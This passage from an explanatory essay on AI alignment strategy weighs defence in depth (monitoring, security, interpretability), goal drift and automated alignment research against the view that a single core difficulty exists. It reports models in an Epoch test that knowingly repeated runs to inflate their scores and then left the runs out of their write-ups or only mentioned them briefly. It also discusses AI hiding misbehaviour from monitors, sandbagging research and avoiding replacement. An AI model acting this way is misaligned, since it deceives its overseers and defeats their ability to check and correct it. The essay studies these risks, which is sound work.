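| Monitoring | A cheap program checks everything the AI does and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one | 31, 35 |
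| Security | Developers treat the AI as an employee who may be disloyal, restrict its access and keep records | 36 |
| Interpretability | Researchers look inside the AI for misalignment that its behaviour conceals | 25, 27, 31 |

Different teams can work on these parts, but each must take account of the others. Shah and colleagues warn that if developers use a monitor's verdicts to train the AI, the AI may learn to hide its bad behaviour, which is the danger in item 27. So the people training the AI may have to avoid using those verdicts, even when using them would improve their own results.

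The second line of defence also cannot fully replace the first. If people ever build superintelligence, Shah and colleagues expect earlier, aligned AI systems to do much of the work of aligning it. A misaligned model under guard might be unable to hurt anyone and still deliberately do this research badly, which people would find hard to detect. A company with excellent security and poor alignment could therefore survive for a while, but it would have no trustworthy help with the next system, so alignment is a bottleneck in this plan too.

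The plan depends on five assumptions about AI development. The first four are that developers will keep using roughly the present methods, that AI will not stop improving at the human level, that very capable systems may arrive by 2030, and that automated research may greatly speed up progress. The fifth, approximate continuity, matters most here. It means that capabilities will not jump by large amounts while computing power and research effort grow gradually, although progress may still be very fast in calendar time. Continuity allows developers to test their methods at each step and to postpone problems that belong to much more capable systems. If AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that could replace all human labour, Shah and colleagues think they would very likely have missed some major problem.

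One of the problems they postpone is goal drift. A model might reason so powerfully while in use that it revised its basic concepts, and its goals might change along with them. This is close to what Soares fears. In April 2025 Shah and colleagues thought goal drift was not yet a serious risk, partly because AI systems were still poor at learning new skills on the fly, for which they cited an earlier version of the ARC-AGI test. They said developers should keep monitoring this ability to notice when goal drift became more plausible.

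That evidence has changed. GPT-6.2 Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-3 removes much of the stated reason for waiting, though it does not show that a model can rethink its own goals. By the plan's own logic, goal drift should probably move from the postponed problems to the current ones.

Shah and colleagues call their approach a research agenda and say that many of its problems are open. They also recommend some investment in slower work, such as agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and agents are. A company can therefore base its main plan on separate problems and still fund research that might address a core difficulty.

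### Who should work on the hard part?

Hubinger thinks today's models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried. He uses a scale from his colleague Chris Olah, on which alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, carrying out the Apollo programme, or solving the mathematical problem of P versus NP. If developers only have to train away the failures they can detect, the problem is at the steam-engine end, and he expects them to succeed. He thinks the Apollo level is still quite possible, because researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the main problems.

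When Hubinger wrote, people could still read what models did and judge whether it was acceptable. The misaligned models they had found also revealed their misalignment, for example by writing down their schemes. He expects both advantages to fade. He is most concerned about training AI systems on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, because a system can do better at those tasks by gaining money and influence and by avoiding replacement. In early 2024 he estimated a 20 to 25 percent chance that this would be catastrophic, compared with 10 to 15 percent for training that accidentally selects a misaligned character and 5 to 10 percent for misalignment from learning to predict text. He has since lowered the last estimate to 1 to 5 percent.

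Hubinger wants people to work on the hard part, but his hard part has several components, and good news about one has not made him much less worried about the largest. He therefore proposes several lines of research, including better oversight of systems more intelligent than their overseers, a science of how training generalizes, and ways to train models to report their intentions honestly. He also wants more model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately misalign to study them. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains that the name refers to the fruit flies and other convenient species that biologists use. Because researchers know what is wrong with such a model, they can tell whether a remedy has worked. Hubinger now wants to build some that reproduce the danger from long tasks before it arises on its own.

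Leike agrees that the hard part, aligning systems whose actions people can no longer understand, is unsolved. He reports that his team spent much of 2025 on tasks without clear right answers and made little progress. But he argues that people need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. In his view, people could still read and understand such a system's work, and if human researchers could eventually find the solution, so could the system.

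Hubinger supports this plan but gives several reasons not to rely on it. Automation will be gradual, so people will probably still be doing a lot of the work when they reach the hard part. They may have to solve some of the hard part to align the automated researcher. People who have never worked on these problems will be poor judges of what the automated researcher produces. And in a race between companies, there may be too little time left at the end.

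The time problem is worse on MIRI's view. In the comments on Soares's review, a reader pointed out that scientists learn about human brains by studying animals, so research on weaker AI systems might help with stronger ones. Bensinger agreed that perfectly understanding weak systems would not be useless. But he thought most researchers were neither trying to understand them that well nor preparing for a change as large as the one from chimpanzees to people. He also expected little time between the first systems with humanlike general intelligence and an accidental catastrophe. The new problem could therefore be harder in practice even if it was easier in principle.

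Leike's plan works only if an AI becomes a good enough researcher before it becomes too capable for people to understand. If Soares is right that AI gains the skills needed for the hard part of alignment during the sharp left turn, developers would have to trust a system that had already gone through it. Leike's best evidence against this is that research is being automated piece by piece. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the team's transcripts. In an informal poll, alignment managers at Anthropic said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools.

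### Can AI invent a training method?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that is closer to a whole research project. Epoch chose a recent training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the technique, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method that worked as well. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

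Neither model came close to matching the human technique's gain. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of it, apparently by copying earlier methods. The method also slowed training, and after Epoch corrected for this the figure was 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and according to their records they knew this would inflate the results. Sol left the repeated runs out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

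Newer models that already knew the human technique also failed to match it fully. GPT-6 Astra did best, partially copying the technique without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the technique but gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that AI still has trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

The test used a single technique and concerned capabilities, not alignment. But it is discouraging for automated alignment research in one respect. The models misrepresented what they had done even though the task had a numerical score that people could check, and much of alignment research has no such score. Being misled about whether the next system is safe could also be fatal, while being misled about a training method wastes money.

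Other evidence from 2026 is similar. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but concludes from two case studies that they cannot yet do open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

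These limits may not last. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a 2026 report from the testing organization METR). The same abilities would speed up the development of more dangerous systems. Shah and colleagues expect AI to accelerate safety and capabilities research about equally at first, because both involve tasks such as running experiments, but they say the longer term is hard to predict.

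A commenter on Leike's essay raises another difficulty, which better models would not necessarily remove. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes, but a thousand copies of one model may all make the same one. The copies also make small judgements throughout the research, such as what to plot and which odd result to investigate, so people cannot check the judgement separately from the rest of the work. A thousand copies of Claude might therefore contribute little more to Soares's hundred uncorrelated agendas than one researcher with a great deal of time.

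### Choosing without knowing whether there is a core

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose 100 researchers who all work on separate problems have a 90 percent chance of solving them in time. Suppose also that there is a 30 percent chance that a core exists and would defeat their solutions anyway. The chance of success is then 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent. If 30 of them move to the core, they have a 20 percent chance of solving it if it exists. The other 70 now have an 85 percent chance of solving the separate problems. The overall chance becomes:

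0.85 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.65

The move helps slightly, but it would do harm if the chance of solving the separate problems fell below about 83 percent. For someone who thinks a core is 70 percent likely, the move is worthwhile as long as that chance stays above about 61 percent. But if the core is still so obscure that 30 people have only a 1 percent chance of solving it, as Cotton-Barratt's reply suggests it might be, then someone who thinks a core is 30 percent likely should leave nearly everyone where they are. Moving all 100 would be the worst choice, because on Soares's own account solving the core is necessary but not sufficient.

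So uncertainty favours a mixture of work on the core and on the separate problems, in proportions that depend on how crowded each is. When many people already work on a visible problem, one more usually adds little. Soares thought in 2022 that most of the field's working hours went to something other than the core, and people who reject his pessimism have made similar complaints. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* was written when one estimate put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at 300. It calls aligning superhuman systems a solvable machine learning problem but says the field is not on track to solve it. If that is still roughly true, the next researcher should probably lean towards the harder problems, unless they have no idea how to make progress on them.

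Some work is useful under either answer. Soares, Hubinger and Shah and colleagues all want more interpretability research, though they differ in how much they hope it will achieve. Model organisms are also useful, because researchers can use them to test whether repairs still work when models become more capable. If the problems are separable, the results would help researchers improve the repairs, and if not, the results would give some warning.

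Working on the problems separately carries a risk that the example leaves out. A company that has fixed ten visible failures may become confident enough to build the next system sooner, and that confidence is misplaced if a core difficulty exists. Companies could reduce this risk by saying beforehand which result would make them stop, but they would also have to be able to stop while their rivals continued.

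Yudkowsky would choose neither policy, since he thinks humanity should back off for now. Some people in the industry support a milder version of that idea. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. More time would help researchers solving problems one at a time, and it would help even more if the remaining problem is a single one that almost nobody has started on.
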